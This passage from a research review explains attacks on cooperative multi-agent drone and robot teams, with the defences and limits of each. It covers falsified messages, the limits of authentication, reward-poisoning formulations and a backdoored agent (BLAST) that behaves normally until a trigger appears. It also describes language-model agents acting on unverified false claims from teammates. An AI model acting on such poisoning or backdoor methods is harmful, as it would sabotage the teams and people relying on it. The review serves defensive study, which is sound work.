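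An attacker can try to stay unnoticed by altering only some messages, some of the time. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) looked for the best messages to alter. Their attacker knows the agents' networks and, at each step it attacks, changes messages to a single agent, the victim. An attack succeeds if the victim changes its action, which they distinguish from the attack's impact on the team.

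For example, suppose a drone values flying on at 10, a slight detour at 9.5 and a turn into its neighbour's path at 2. The usual attack makes the preferred action less likely, whatever replaces it, so it may achieve only the harmless detour. Standen and colleagues propose two other loss functions, the formulas that tell the attacker in which direction to change a message:

- The *maximum loss* pushes the victim towards the action it values least, here the turn. This does the most harm if it works, but is harder to achieve.
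- The *weighted loss* makes every action more likely in proportion to how bad it is. It maximises Σ D(a) log p(a) / Σ D(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a and D(a) is the difference between its value and that of the best action. In the example, the turn gets 94 per cent of the weight and the detour 6 per cent.

The attacker then measures how strongly the loss L reacts to a small change in each incoming message. For the message from agent j to agent i, this is

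P(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L/∂mᵢⱼₖ|,

where mᵢⱼₖ is the k-th number in the message. The attacker alters the messages with the highest P. The victim is the agent for which the selected messages have the highest total, and the attacker strikes only when that total exceeds a threshold.

The tests covered 30 scenarios, combining five simulated tasks, two ways of communicating, and attacks on about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the steps. The new methods improved the attack in half of the scenarios. Choosing messages by P did about as much harm as choosing them at random, or more, in 29 of the 30, but in many of these the difference was not significant.

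The most dramatic results come from a large traffic task, in which up to 20 vehicles cross four junctions and share their observations. The earlier methods in the table choose victims and moments by looking at the values an agent assigns to its actions. These are the results for attacks on half the steps:

| Attack | Attacked steps on which the victim's action changed | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
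| None | – | 0.14 |
| Earlier method: high ratio of best to worst value | 100% | 0.16 |
| Earlier method: high best value | 100% | 2.83 |
| Earlier method: large gap between best and worst value | 96% | 15.23 |
| Weighted loss | 99% | 17.29 |
| Maximum loss | 99% | 18.03 |

The first of the earlier methods changed the victim's action every time but caused almost no extra collisions. A defender who ranks these attacks by counting changed actions would therefore get the order wrong.

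Vehicles in this task can only stop or go, so all the loss functions push a victim towards the same alternative. Yet the new selection method barely hurt the team when it used the usual loss, probably because the loss also determines when and whom the method attacks. With two actions, the usual loss's sensitivity to a message is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the preferred action, so the method tends to attack when the victim is undecided and either action will do. The maximum loss's sensitivity is proportional to p, so the method tends to attack when the victim is sure, often because the other action would cause a crash.

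The choice of message mattered less here. Random messages did slightly more damage than selected ones in the large task, but selected messages did more in a smaller version with one junction. When the attack covered three-quarters of the steps, the gap method caused 22 collisions per episode, compared with 14 to 15 for the new methods.

Teams that had learned to communicate with four fixed messages were far more robust. In the large traffic task, no attack caused more than 0.67 collisions per episode. A simple defence for such teams is to replace each incoming message with the nearest valid one. The four messages were at least 2 units apart and the attacker could shift a message by at most 1, so this defence would have undone practically every change and forced an attacker to replace whole messages.

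Some attacks even improved the team's performance. In a navigation task, altering messages on a quarter of the steps raised the team's reward from 1.56 to about 2.0. The attack relies on the agents' own estimates of which action is best, and those estimates must have been wrong.

Standen and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge and the agents no defences to find the worst case. This does not establish whether a real opponent could reach the most harmful message. *MESA* (2026), a method for teams of language-model agents, distinguishes how much harm false content on a channel would do (its criticality) from whether a particular attacker can put false content there (its exposure).

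### What encryption and authentication stop

Encryption makes messages unreadable to outsiders. Authentication adds a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver uses this code to check who sent the message and whether anyone has changed it. If the message also contains a counter or the time, the receiver can recognise recordings of old messages.

Together these measures stop an outsider from inserting messages or altering them unnoticed. If an attacker flips bits on the radio link, for example, the damaged messages will have invalid codes. But the receiver can only discard them, so the attacker can still block messages by damaging them. For a robot that depends on its teammates to see the target, losing messages may be almost as bad as receiving false ones.

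Authentication does not stop jamming. It can reveal that a message is late if the drones' clocks agree, but it can't supply the missing information. A compromised drone has a valid key, so its false altitude report of 150 m carries a correct authentication code in every round. If the whole team shares one key, the compromised drone can also send false altitudes in its teammates' names. Giving each drone a separate key prevents this impersonation, but the compromised drone can still send false altitudes in its own name.

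Digital signatures, which any drone can verify and pass on, help when a drone sends conflicting reports to the others. The honest drones can compare the signed reports of 150 m and 50 m and prove that one drone sent both. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages make agreement possible with any number of traitors. The honest drones then agree on what the traitor reported, but the report may still be false.

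A correctly signed message may also be false because the drone that sent it had bad data. For example, if a false satellite signal shifts a drone's position estimate by 60 m, the drone reports the wrong position with a valid signature. Authentication would have accepted every corrupted broadcast in the air traffic that Zongo and colleagues simulated.

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested these limits in simulation. The drones collect data from ground sensors, and a language model decides which sensors they visit based on reports of how much data each sensor holds, its energy and its radio link. False reports can divert the drones from sensors whose memory is about to overflow. Checking where a report came from stopped an attacker who could only tamper with it in transit, but not one who controlled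 the software that wrote it.

Further checks used one of two detectors to compare the reports with the system's own predictions. When a detector rejected a report, the system used the last accepted one instead. The attacker's intended assignment then took effect in 0.1 per cent of time steps, down from 6.6 per cent. But relying on old reports increased total data loss by 79 per cent with one detector and 74 per cent with the other, compared with the undefended system.

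### Messages in plain text

The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) describes drones that use language models to exchange short statements, for example that a road is blocked or that the team needs a relay, instead of lists of numbers. People can read these messages, which makes failures easier to investigate. But plausible statements are also easy to invent, and a drone often has no instrument to check them.

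Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, found that robots often act on unverified claims from teammates, including false handovers, even when they would refuse the same claim from an outsider. One of their tasks combined six ground robots with three small drones. False claims spread most when the robots talked to each other directly, and least when a central planner collected their reports. Requiring a source and evidence for each claim cut the rate of rule violations from 70.0 to 36.6 per cent. Authentication would not catch a false claim that an honest robot repeats from an outsider, because the robot really did send the message.

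Too many true messages can also do harm. In *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms*, Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues (2026) simulated ten drones searching for survivors, each with its own small language model. The drones completed only 70 to 85 per cent of missions when they passed on everything they learned, and none when the models decided what to forward. With a fixed rule that forwarded only what was new to the receiver, they succeeded in every run, and the data sent fell from 6 or 7 MB to less than 0.5 MB. The study had no attacker, but it suggests that one might disrupt such a team by flooding it with individually harmless messages.

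Language models may also respond differently from drones that average when one drone lies about an altitude. Drones that average always agree with one another and drift towards the false value. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of small language models try to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Even without liars, only 41.6 per cent of runs ended in valid agreement. With liars, the honest agents seldom settled on a wrong number and usually ran out of time before agreeing.

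In runs without any liars, mentioning possible liars in the instructions lowered the larger of two models' rate of valid agreement from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. These were general-purpose models that had not been specially trained for the task, and in runs with liars, each liar had to send everyone the same message. A drone team that failed to agree in this way would not climb to 145 m, but it would use up battery without settling on an altitude.

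## What happens when the outcomes a team learns from are falsified?

A false message misleads a team while the team acts on it, but a false outcome can do harm for longer because it enters the records or the policy that the drones use on later flights.

### When drones learn from outcomes

Many trained drones, such as the pursuing quadrotors described earlier, learn from outcomes only before they fly. To falsify those outcomes, an adversary has to reach the simulator, the stored training data or the contractor who does the training. If engineers retrain a policy on flight logs between missions, false entries in those logs can also affect the next version.

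Other drones keep learning in flight, for example by counting how often each route or tactic has worked and preferring the more successful ones. *Covertness Recovery in Multi-RAT UAV Swarms Under Post-Detection Threat Escalation* (2026) simulates three drones, each with four kinds of radio, that keep learning through sequences of 30 tasks with escalating threats. In *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025), drones separately learn to withstand attacks that overload their network, then merge their policies, giving more weight to those that earned more reward. An adversary could exploit this kind of merging by inflating one drone's reported reward. If the weights were proportional to reported reward, one drone in a team of five that reported ten times as much reward as each teammate would supply 71 per cent of the merged policy.

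### False reports of finished work

A team with frozen policies still plans from records of what it has done, even though it does not learn from rewards. Suppose that in the woodland search, the records show strip 3 as searched after every sweep, although no drone went there. A compromised drone 3 might have reported searching it while circling out of its teammates' sight. The other drones search their own strips as before. After one sweep, the team's maps are as wrong as they were after the failed handover, and the error then grows.

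| Sweeps without a find | Strip 3 on the team's maps | True probability for strip 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 20% | 41% |
| 3 | 20% | 54% |

A rule that lets unrenewed claims fade, like Horaira's, would not reopen the strip, because nobody has to renew a claim to finished work.

In delivery and transport tasks, the damage can spread further because a false report changes which robot serves which request. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* describes how the effects carry over as the planner reassigns robots, requests expire and unserved demand builds up. The paper also notes that earlier work on resilient task allocation dealt with failures and disturbances, not with manipulation of the information used to assign tasks.

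*Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) argues that task outcomes are a better basis for judging the system when agents might not carry out their work as instructed. This helps only if a source other than the robot that did the task confirms the outcome. In *HoLA Robots* (2023), a central planner that relied on the robots' reports of their own positions missed essentially all of a hostile robot's forbidden detours. The proposed remedy includes having the robots report what they see of one another.

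### The better route looks worse

Suppose a drone can reach its destination by route A, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or by route B, which succeeds with probability 0.5. It records each outcome and prefers the route with the better record. If random errors flip any outcome with probability p, a route with a true success rate q appears to succeed at the rate

q′ = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p + (1 − 2p)q.

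The apparent difference between the routes is 0.3(1 − 2p), which is positive for every p below 0.5, so random errors below that rate don't reverse the ranking in the long run. They do slow learning, and at p = 0.4 the drone needs about 30 times as many flights to tell the routes apart as it would without errors.

An adversary would alter only the outcomes that affect which route looks better. If it turns a fraction f of route A's successes into apparent failures, A looks worse than route B once 0.8(1 − f) < 0.5, which means f > 37.5 per cent. After 100 flights on each route, with 80 successes on A and 50 on B, changing 31 of A's successes, or 15.5 per cent of all 200 entries, leaves A with 49 recorded successes and B with 50. Random errors in the same share of entries would typically leave A well ahead, at about 71 to 50.

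The comparison assumes that random errors affect both routes and both outcomes equally. If trees along route A blocked 40 per cent of its success reports, and the drone counted each missing report as a failure, A would appear to succeed only 48 per cent of the time, even with no adversary.

An adversary can falsify fewer outcomes if it targets the early ones. Suppose the drone tries each route ten times, with eight successes on A and five on B, and then keeps to the better one. Reporting four of the successes on A as failures is enough to make it choose B. It then never flies A again, so it collects no evidence that could correct the mistake. Imani and Lan warn that learning can reinforce an error, and this is one way it can happen. If the drone instead returned to A occasionally, the adversary would have to falsify some of those outcomes too.

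Research on single learners also finds that it matters which outcomes an attacker falsifies. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its chosen changes to recorded rewards were much more efficient than random ones. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which is about controlling a wireless network, considers an attacker who waits until the learner is doing well and then shrinks its rewards or reverses their sign, so the learner comes to treat good actions as harmful.

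### Two drones with different records

Now suppose two drones must fly the same route together because one films and the other relays the pictures. Each keeps its own record of the same 200 earlier flights, and the adversary can change 31 outcomes in a record, as before.

| Falsified records | Drone 1 chooses | Drone 2 chooses | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A | A | 80% |
| Both | B | B | 50% |
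| Only drone 2's | A | B | none |

When only one drone's record is falsified, the team fails every time, even though each drone chooses well according to its own record. Falsifying both records takes twice as many changes but does less harm. Similarly, position errors in the woodland search did the least damage when they all pointed the same way.

If the drones keep learning, real failures can undo the attack. After three failed missions, drone 2's record for B drops to 50 successes in 103 flights, or 48.5 per cent. This is below its 49 per cent for A, so drone 2 switches back to A. If the adversary had changed 40 outcomes instead of 31, the switch would take 26 failures. An adversary who still has access to the record can keep falsifying it.

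The formal model gives the whole team one reward, so the two records should be identical. Comparing them would reveal the difference, unless the adversary can also falsify the comparison.

### The smallest alteration that works

Researchers call the deliberate falsification of rewards *reward poisoning*. They usually describe it as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker alters the rewards as little as possible while making sure that the learner adopts a target policy. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, write this for a single learner as

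minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ(π†, R̂) ≥ ρ(π, R̂) + ε for every other policy π.

Here R is the true reward for each state and action, R̂ is the false reward, π† is the target policy, ρ is a policy's average reward per step, and ε is a safety margin. In the example with two routes, the target policy is to fly route B. If the attacker alters only route A's rewards, it has to lower their average by 0.3 + ε, which matches the 31 changes in 100 flights.

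With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, too many to compare. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only needs to compare the target policy with the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state. Their program solved such a problem in less than a second. They also proved that a solution always exists if the false rewards may take any value. The attacker must know the true rewards and how actions change the state, but not the learning algorithm.

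When a drone learns as it operates, each false reward adds to the total alteration the attacker has to make. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore lower only the rewards for actions other than the target ones. As the learner settles on the target policy, it tries those other actions less and less often, so the average alteration per step shrinks towards zero. A simulation with four states confirmed this. An attack that also altered the rewards for target actions had to keep altering rewards at a steady rate.

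### Poisoned data for a whole team

In a team, an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from a stored data set. Their attacker makes each target action dominant, meaning that it appears best whatever the teammates do. For decisions with a single step, the condition is

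R̂ᵢ(πᵢ†, a₋ᵢ) ≥ R̂ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι

for every agent i, every other action aᵢ it could take and every combination a₋ᵢ of its teammates' actions, where ι is a small margin. Finding the smallest total change that meets this condition is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The same is true for tasks with many steps.

Suppose the two drones' data cover all four combinations of routes equally often. The average reward is 0.8 if both fly A, 0.5 if both fly B, and 0 if they separate. To make both choose B, the attacker has to make B look better than A to each drone even when the other flies A. This requires closing a gap of 0.8 in each drone's rewards, or 1.6 in all, plus the margins. To send drone 1 along A and drone 2 along B, the attacker has to close a gap of 0.5 for drone 1 and 0.8 for drone 2, or 1.3 in all, again plus the margins. Splitting the team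 therefore requires less change to the rewards, and it is more harmful because the team's average reward falls to 0 instead of 0.5.

Attacking a larger team can require much more falsification, because the attacker has to consider every combination of the teammates' actions. Wu, McMahan and colleagues constructed data sets for which the amount of falsification needed grows in proportion to n·Aⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of agents and A is the number of actions available to each. With two actions, this factor is 80 for five agents and 5,120 for ten.

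The data must also contain every joint action in every state, or there will be some learners the attacker cannot steer. Real flight logs are unlikely to be that complete. But these requirements are for dictating every agent's behaviour, and an opponent who only wants the team to fail may need much less. The paper contains proofs but no experiments. In 2022, Wu, McMahan and colleagues knew of no defence for this setting.

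### When false rewards are not enough

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) considers an attacker who stands between the agents and their environment while they learn, and can change rewards, actions or both. True rewards lie between 0 and 1. If false rewards may fall outside this range, altering rewards alone always works, but such values are easy to detect. If false rewards must stay within the range, then for some tasks and target policies no reward-only attack succeeds with little tampering.

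For example, suppose the attacker wants the drone to fly a third route, C, which never succeeds and so earns 0. To keep its total changes to the rewards small, the attacker has to leave C's rewards alone. But it cannot push the rewards for A and B below 0, so at best it can make all three routes look equally bad. This removes the drone's preference for A without making it prefer C.

Altering actions alone has similar limits, so Liu and Lai alter both actions and rewards. Whenever an agent picks an action other than the target, the attacker replaces it with the target action and sets the agent's reward to 0. The agents learn that only the target behaviour earns reward, provided that it does earn some in the original task. The number of interventions grows more slowly than the number of steps, and the attacker does not need to know the task or the learning algorithm. The work is again theoretical,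 without experiments. An opponent who can override every drone's actions already controls the team, so the result matters most where this access is temporary, for instance in a training simulator.

Some tasks resist reward poisoning even when the learner has no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives a test for this in single-agent tasks where the reward is a linear function of features of the state and action. The attacker may substitute another linear function of limited size, but must leave the rewards for target actions unchanged. The test calculates the largest margin, ε*, by which such a substitution can make the target policy appear best. If ε* is positive, the attacker needs to change rewards less per episode as learning goes on. If it is zero or negative, the attacker has to keep changing them for as long as the learner learns.

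This does not contradict the finding by Rakhsha and colleagues that a solution always exists. Their attacker can set the reward for each state and action separately and without limit, whereas in a linear model, lowering the reward for one action also changes the rewards for similar actions.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks, such as making a legged robot run, using 100 learned models for each prediction. The attack succeeded against 97 to 100 per cent of the models the test classed as vulnerable, and failed against 88 to 93 per cent of those it classed as robust. The models were linear approximations, so a task classed as robust may still be vulnerable in its original form. Nobody seems to have extended the test to teams.

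### Retraining a single agent

An attacker may be able to manipulate a team by falsifying only one member's rewards. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) took trained teams and retrained one agent with partly false rewards, leaving its teammates unchanged. The false rewards favoured actions that drew teammates towards situations in which the team had done badly. They applied only after a nearby opposing unit moved in a particular pattern, so the agent learned to behave normally until it saw that signal. Attackers could do this if they supplied one member of the team or were hired to train it.

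These are the shares of StarCraft battles won by teams of eight, for three learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Original team | One agent retrained, no signal | One agent retrained, signal given |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |

An acceptance test without the signal would show only a small loss, which engineers could easily attribute to chance. Part of the damage probably comes from losing one fighter in a close battle, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. But replays show the retrained agent leaving the fight while staying in its teammates' view. Some teammates moved to bad positions in response, and the rest no longer concentrated their fire. In a second task, where eight agents surround moving targets, the teammates' rewards also fell, and most did not recover quickly after the attack ended.

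### Tests on robots and drones

Outcome feedback appears to be the least tested of a drone team's three inputs. The work on false rewards in teams consists of proofs and of tests in computer games and on simulated ground robots. The review of reward attacks in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites only two papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning (Liu and Lai; Wu and colleagues) and one on federated learning, in which several devices train a shared model.

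*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to robotics. Its simulated wheeled robots learn to give one another rewards for helpful behaviour. In one task, some robots have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. A hostile robot gave its teammates 50 points whatever they did. The team succeeded occasionally during roughly the first 1,800 episodes, while the robots were still exploring, but then its success rate collapsed.

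Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the robots stop changing their behaviour because the false reward is much larger than all the others. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change which action is best in a single step. The large false rewards may have obscured the small differences from which the robots had to learn. If an episode ended when a robot escaped, they may also have made staying in the room more rewarding. A limit on rewards would have stopped this attack, since the task's own rewards never exceed 10. It is unclear whether smaller false rewards would work.

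Manipulating the exchange of rewards did not always hurt the team. When one of four robots ignored the rewards it received in the exchange and pursued only its own reward from the task, the team learned the best solution in 10,500 episodes instead of 14,000.

*Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for UAV Systems* (2023) reports the closest test on drones, a simulation in which nine drones had to reach nine landmarks without colliding while three of them sent false positions to the others. The rewards were not falsified, but the false positions were sent during training, so the drones learned to connect true rewards with false situations. With three ordinary learning algorithms, the average reward over 5,000 training episodes was −74, −100 and −121. With a defence designed for such attacks, it was −48, and the drones learned almost as well as without an attack.

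The defence combines the drones' reports by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of false reports can move this point only a limited distance. In a team of five, the average reward was −17 without an attack. Under an ordinary algorithm, one hostile drone reduced it to −72 and two reduced it to −85. With the defence, it stayed at −17 in both cases. The defence did not help when three of the five drones were hostile.

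The attack in the larger test was crude enough that a simple plausibility check would have caught most of the position errors. They averaged 500 units, although the drones flew at speeds of at most 1 and an episode lasted 25 steps. The defence also assumes that hostile drones do not collude, and it estimates their number from the team's rewards and penalties. An adversary who could falsify those as well might make the team appear to be performing well, and the defence would then trust too many reports.

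## When do small manipulations add up to a sudden collapse?

The attacks described so far mostly falsify one of a team's inputs at a time. Imani and Lan claim that small disturbances of observations, messages and outcomes accumulate over successive decisions until the team fails abruptly, even though no drone is broken. A simple model helps work out when that could happen.

### How fast the team corrects itself

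Let e be the team's shared error, for example the difference between the drones' true spacing and the spacing on their maps. In each decision cycle the drones correct part of the old error, and the adversary adds a new push b:

e(new) = ρ · e(old) + b.

Here ρ is the share of the error that survives one cycle. If the error starts at zero and ρ is below 1, the error after t cycles is

e(t) = b (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ),

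which approaches b / (1 − ρ).

Suppose each push is 1 m and the drones have a safety margin of 30 m. A team with ρ = 0.9 removes a tenth of its error in every cycle, so its error settles at 10 m, however long the adversary continues. A team with ρ = 0.98 removes only a fiftieth, so its error rises toward 50 m and passes the margin at cycle 46.

The error grows by 1 m in the first cycle and by only 0.4 m in the 46th, so it does not jump when the failure occurs. But an operator who sees only whether the drones keep a safe distance would record 45 normal cycles and then a breakdown.

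The outcome also depends sharply on the size of the push. The error can pass 30 m only if b exceeds 30(1 − ρ), which is 0.6 m for the slow team and 3 m for the fast one. Against the slow team, a push of 0.59 m never succeeds, while a push of 0.61 m succeeds after 204 cycles.

Random pushes accumulate much less than steady ones. If each 1 m push goes left or right at random, the typical error is 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 5 m for the slow team. Pushing steadily in one direction is therefore ten times as effective as pushing at random against the slow team, but only about four times as effective against the fast one.

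Disturbances to different inputs can add up. If false observations, messages and outcomes each push the slow team by 0.3 m per cycle, each alone leads to an error of 15 m. Together they lead to an error of 45 m, and the error passes the margin at cycle 55. False outcomes might also teach the drones to correct themselves less. If they raised ρ from 0.9 to 0.98, a push of 1 m per cycle would lead to an error of 50 m instead of 10 m.

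### Errors that keep growing by themselves

In this model the error starts to shrink as soon as the adversary stops. With ρ = 0.98, it halves in about 34 cycles. A worse failure occurs if a large error stops the drones from correcting it.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 while the error is below 9 m, but beyond that the drones lose sight of one another and ρ rises to 1.05. A push of 0.89 m per cycle never raises the error to 9 m. A push of 1 m per cycle takes the error past 9 m at cycle 22 and past 30 m at cycle 34. Even if the adversary stops at cycle 22, the error keeps growing and passes 30 m at cycle 47.

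Imani and Lan describe "cascading" miscoordination, which fits this second case better than the first. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by ending the attack and checking whether the team recovers.

### Attacking the agents that help

A StarCraft battle between equal sides resembles the second case, because a team that has lost a fighter does less damage and so tends to lose the next one sooner.

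*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on the way such teams recover. The attack first forces one randomly chosen agent to take a harmful action. Teammates normally respond by healing that agent or moving to protect it, so for the next three steps the attack forces harmful actions on the teammates most likely to respond. In the model's terms, the first step adds a push and the next three weaken the correction.

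The attack identifies the teammates most likely to respond by calculating how a learning update after the first step would change each one's preferences among its actions, then picking those whose preferences would change most. It chooses when to start by using a network that predicts the next steps of the battle, favouring starting points with the greatest predicted loss.

The table compares win rates under this attack with those under an earlier method that disturbs one agent at a time. Both methods act on the same number of steps, either four or eight per battle.

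| Battle | Responders attacked | No attack | One agent at a time | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 1 | 99.2% | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 1 | 99.2% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| 5 mixed units against 5 | 2 | 98.0% | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| 8 marines against 8 | 3 | 97.6% | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| 9 mixed units against 9 | 4 | 99.1% | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| 10 mixed units against 10 | 4 | 99.2% | 70.6% | 10.4% |
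| Average | | 98.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |

Part of the difference comes from the number of altered actions. With eight marines, the Wolfpack attack alters up to ten actions per battle and the earlier method up to four. The two methods have the same limit only in the first two battles, where the Wolfpack attack did more damage in one and the earlier method did more in the other. For teams trained with two other algorithms, the Wolfpack attack did more damage in both battles, but in three of the four comparisons the difference was only 3 to 9 percentage points.

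A further test gives better evidence that timing and sequence matter. Lee and colleagues kept the number of attacks the same but started the attack at random moments instead of chosen ones, and it did less damage in both battles they tried. The same happened when they attacked the teammates nearest to the first victim instead of those most likely to respond.

The Wolfpack attack is brief, but each disturbance is not small, because it replaces a whole action. An attacker who can only shift observations slightly may be unable to cause the same actions.

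### Blocking a control signal at the right time

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studied how little jamming it takes to crash a single vehicle. In one simulation, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane receives its control commands over a radio link. While the adversary blocks the link, the motors keep following the last command. The adversary learns by trial and error when and how long to block, and is penalized for blocking a lot.

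The theory in the paper resembles the accumulation model with two values of ρ. While the link works, the controller shrinks any deviation from stable flight. While the adversary blocks it, the deviation can grow by a factor of up to G per time step. If V measures the square of the deviation, the number N of blocked steps needed for a crash satisfies

N ≥ ln(V_crit / V₀) / (2 ln G),

where V₀ is the starting value and V_crit is the value at which the vehicle can become unsafe. For the quadrotor, G is 1.26 per step of 0.04 seconds, so a crash takes at least five blocked steps, or 0.2 seconds. This is a minimum for a simplified, linear version of the vehicle. In the full simulation, blocking the link for 3.2 seconds from the start crashed 91 per cent of flights.

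The table shows the average number of seconds of blocking per crash. The greedy method blocks the link whenever it predicts that doing so will destabilise the drone at the next step.

| Quadrotor's controller | Regular bursts | Greedy method | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, updates every 0.04 s | 1.99 | 2.07 | 0.76 |
| Trained, updates every 0.11 s on average | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
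| Trained, updates every 0.21 s on average | 0.64 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Trained, updates every 0.26 s on average | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

Jamming with learned timing crashed every flight, while the greedy method crashed 58 per cent of flights with the conventional controller. But against two of the four controllers, regular bursts needed less jamming than learned timing. Haroon and colleagues explain that the rhythm of the bursts happened to match the controllers' updates.

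The paper calls these attacks "sparse", which describes the total amount of jamming better than its pattern. Against the conventional controller, the learned adversary blocked the link 91 per cent of the time until the crash. The theory suggests this is because every gap gives the controller a chance to correct, so for a given amount of blocking, the upper limit on the deviation is highest when the blocking is continuous.

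These results concern single vehicles that depend on a radio link for control. The drones in the woodland search calculate their commands on board, so jamming the radio between them would not crash them in this way. Gaps may still have a similar effect, since one true position report can undo much of the harm from several missing ones.

### What makes a moment critical

Imani and Lan expect an adversary to strike when a team replans, hands over a task, resolves conflicting flight paths or changes roles. A small error at these moments can change a decision, and the drones act on that decision before they can correct the error.

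Replanning can prolong the effect of a brief error. Suppose the search team divides up the remaining woodland every five minutes, and the drones might normally correct an error in their maps within ten seconds. If the error is present when they divide the woodland, it can affect the search for the next five minutes.

A failed handover, like the one between drones 2 and 4, can also last, because neither drone has a reason to check afterwards.

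Drones have little time to correct errors when avoiding a collision. Two drones flying towards each other at 50 km/h each get 28 m closer every second. If they start 100 m apart, they meet in 3.6 seconds, which leaves time for three position reports. If each report removes a tenth of the remaining error, an error of 10 m is still 7.3 m after the third.

Critical moments can be a small part of a mission. For example, four five-second handovers take up 20 seconds of a 30-minute flight. A random, instantaneous disturbance would hit a handover in about 1 mission out of 90, but an adversary who recognises handovers could hit one every time. In the large traffic task of Standen and colleagues, attacks on a quarter of the steps caused 0.17 or 8.08 collisions per episode, depending on the rule used to choose the moment and the victim.

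### Why a linear bound does not rule out sudden failure

Zongo and colleagues proved that a team's expected loss of return grows at most in proportion to R, the probability that an observation is false. The accumulation model can produce both a loss within this limit and a sudden collapse, although the two seem to contradict each other.

Suppose the adversary's 1 m push occurs in each cycle with probability R, independently of the other cycles. The slow team's average error is then 50R metres, and the error usually stays within 2.5 m of this average. Doubling R from 0.35 to 0.7 doubles the average error from 17.5 m to 35 m. Because the team fails when its error exceeds the 30 m margin, it goes from almost never failing to failing nearly always.

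Near-collisions in the simulations by Zongo and colleagues followed a similar pattern, staying close to zero at low values of R and then increasing.

Their bound also assumes that observations are falsified at random. On a 500-second flight with R = 0.1, an aircraft receives about 50 false observations, but almost never ten in a row. An adversary who could choose when to falsify observations would need only ten of the 50 to cover the last ten seconds before an encounter.

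When the adversary attacks throughout an episode, the theory allows faster growth. Zhu and colleagues' one-step bound is proportional to m²ε for m compromised agents and input changes of up to ε. When they extend it to the safety cost of a whole episode, they add a second term, proportional to m³ε². This term accounts for drift, in which each altered action leads the team into a situation it would not otherwise have reached, and the next alteration starts from there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is larger once mεL exceeds about 0.005, where L measures how sharply the policies react to changes in their inputs. The bound is only an upper limit, and the measured costs grew more slowly.

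### Attacks that combine two kinds of manipulation

If manipulations reinforce one another, a joint attack should do more damage than the total from each attack used alone. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) provides figures for checking this. Its simulated agents chase prey in teams of three or six. The joint attack first alters what the agents observe, then the actions they choose in response.

The largest loss for a team without defences occurred when the attack hit all three members of a team that normally earned a reward of 194.7:

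| Attack | Reward lost |
|---|---|
| False observations only | 5.5 |
| Altered actions only | 15.3 |
| Both | 19.3 |
| Random noise of the same size in both | 17.4 |

The joint attack reduced the team's reward by 9.9 per cent, slightly less than the sum of the losses from the two attacks made separately. Attacks hardly affected one of the four undefended teams. For the other three, the losses from joint attacks were 93 per cent of the sum of the losses from separate attacks.

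Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe a synergy, because the joint attack did more damage than either part alone in 10 of 12 settings. But the joint attack also used the budgets of both parts, so it would do more damage even if the losses only added up. Its advantage over random noise could be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of about 1.8.

The experiment does not rule out a collapse either. It used small disturbances, and a team chasing prey may catch less as the disturbance grows, without reaching a threshold where it fails completely.

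Lee and colleagues, who had earlier developed the Wolfpack attack, combined hidden observations with altered actions in an interaction-breaking attack. It divides a team into two groups, hides each group from the other, and replaces some actions with ones that have as little connection as possible to what the other group is doing. In one StarCraft battle, this drove a medical unit away from the wounded teammates it would normally have healed. Several teams trained against other attacks coped well with those attacks but did much worse against this one. The main comparison covers only the combined attack, so it does not show whether the two kinds of manipulation reinforce each other.

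No experiment appears to have manipulated a team's observations, messages and outcome feedback together, so it remains a hypothesis that the three combine to cause a sudden collapse. To test it, researchers would have to compare the loss from the combined attack with the sum of the losses from each attack alone, then end the attack to see whether the team recovers.

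## What must the adversary know, and has this happened outside simulation?

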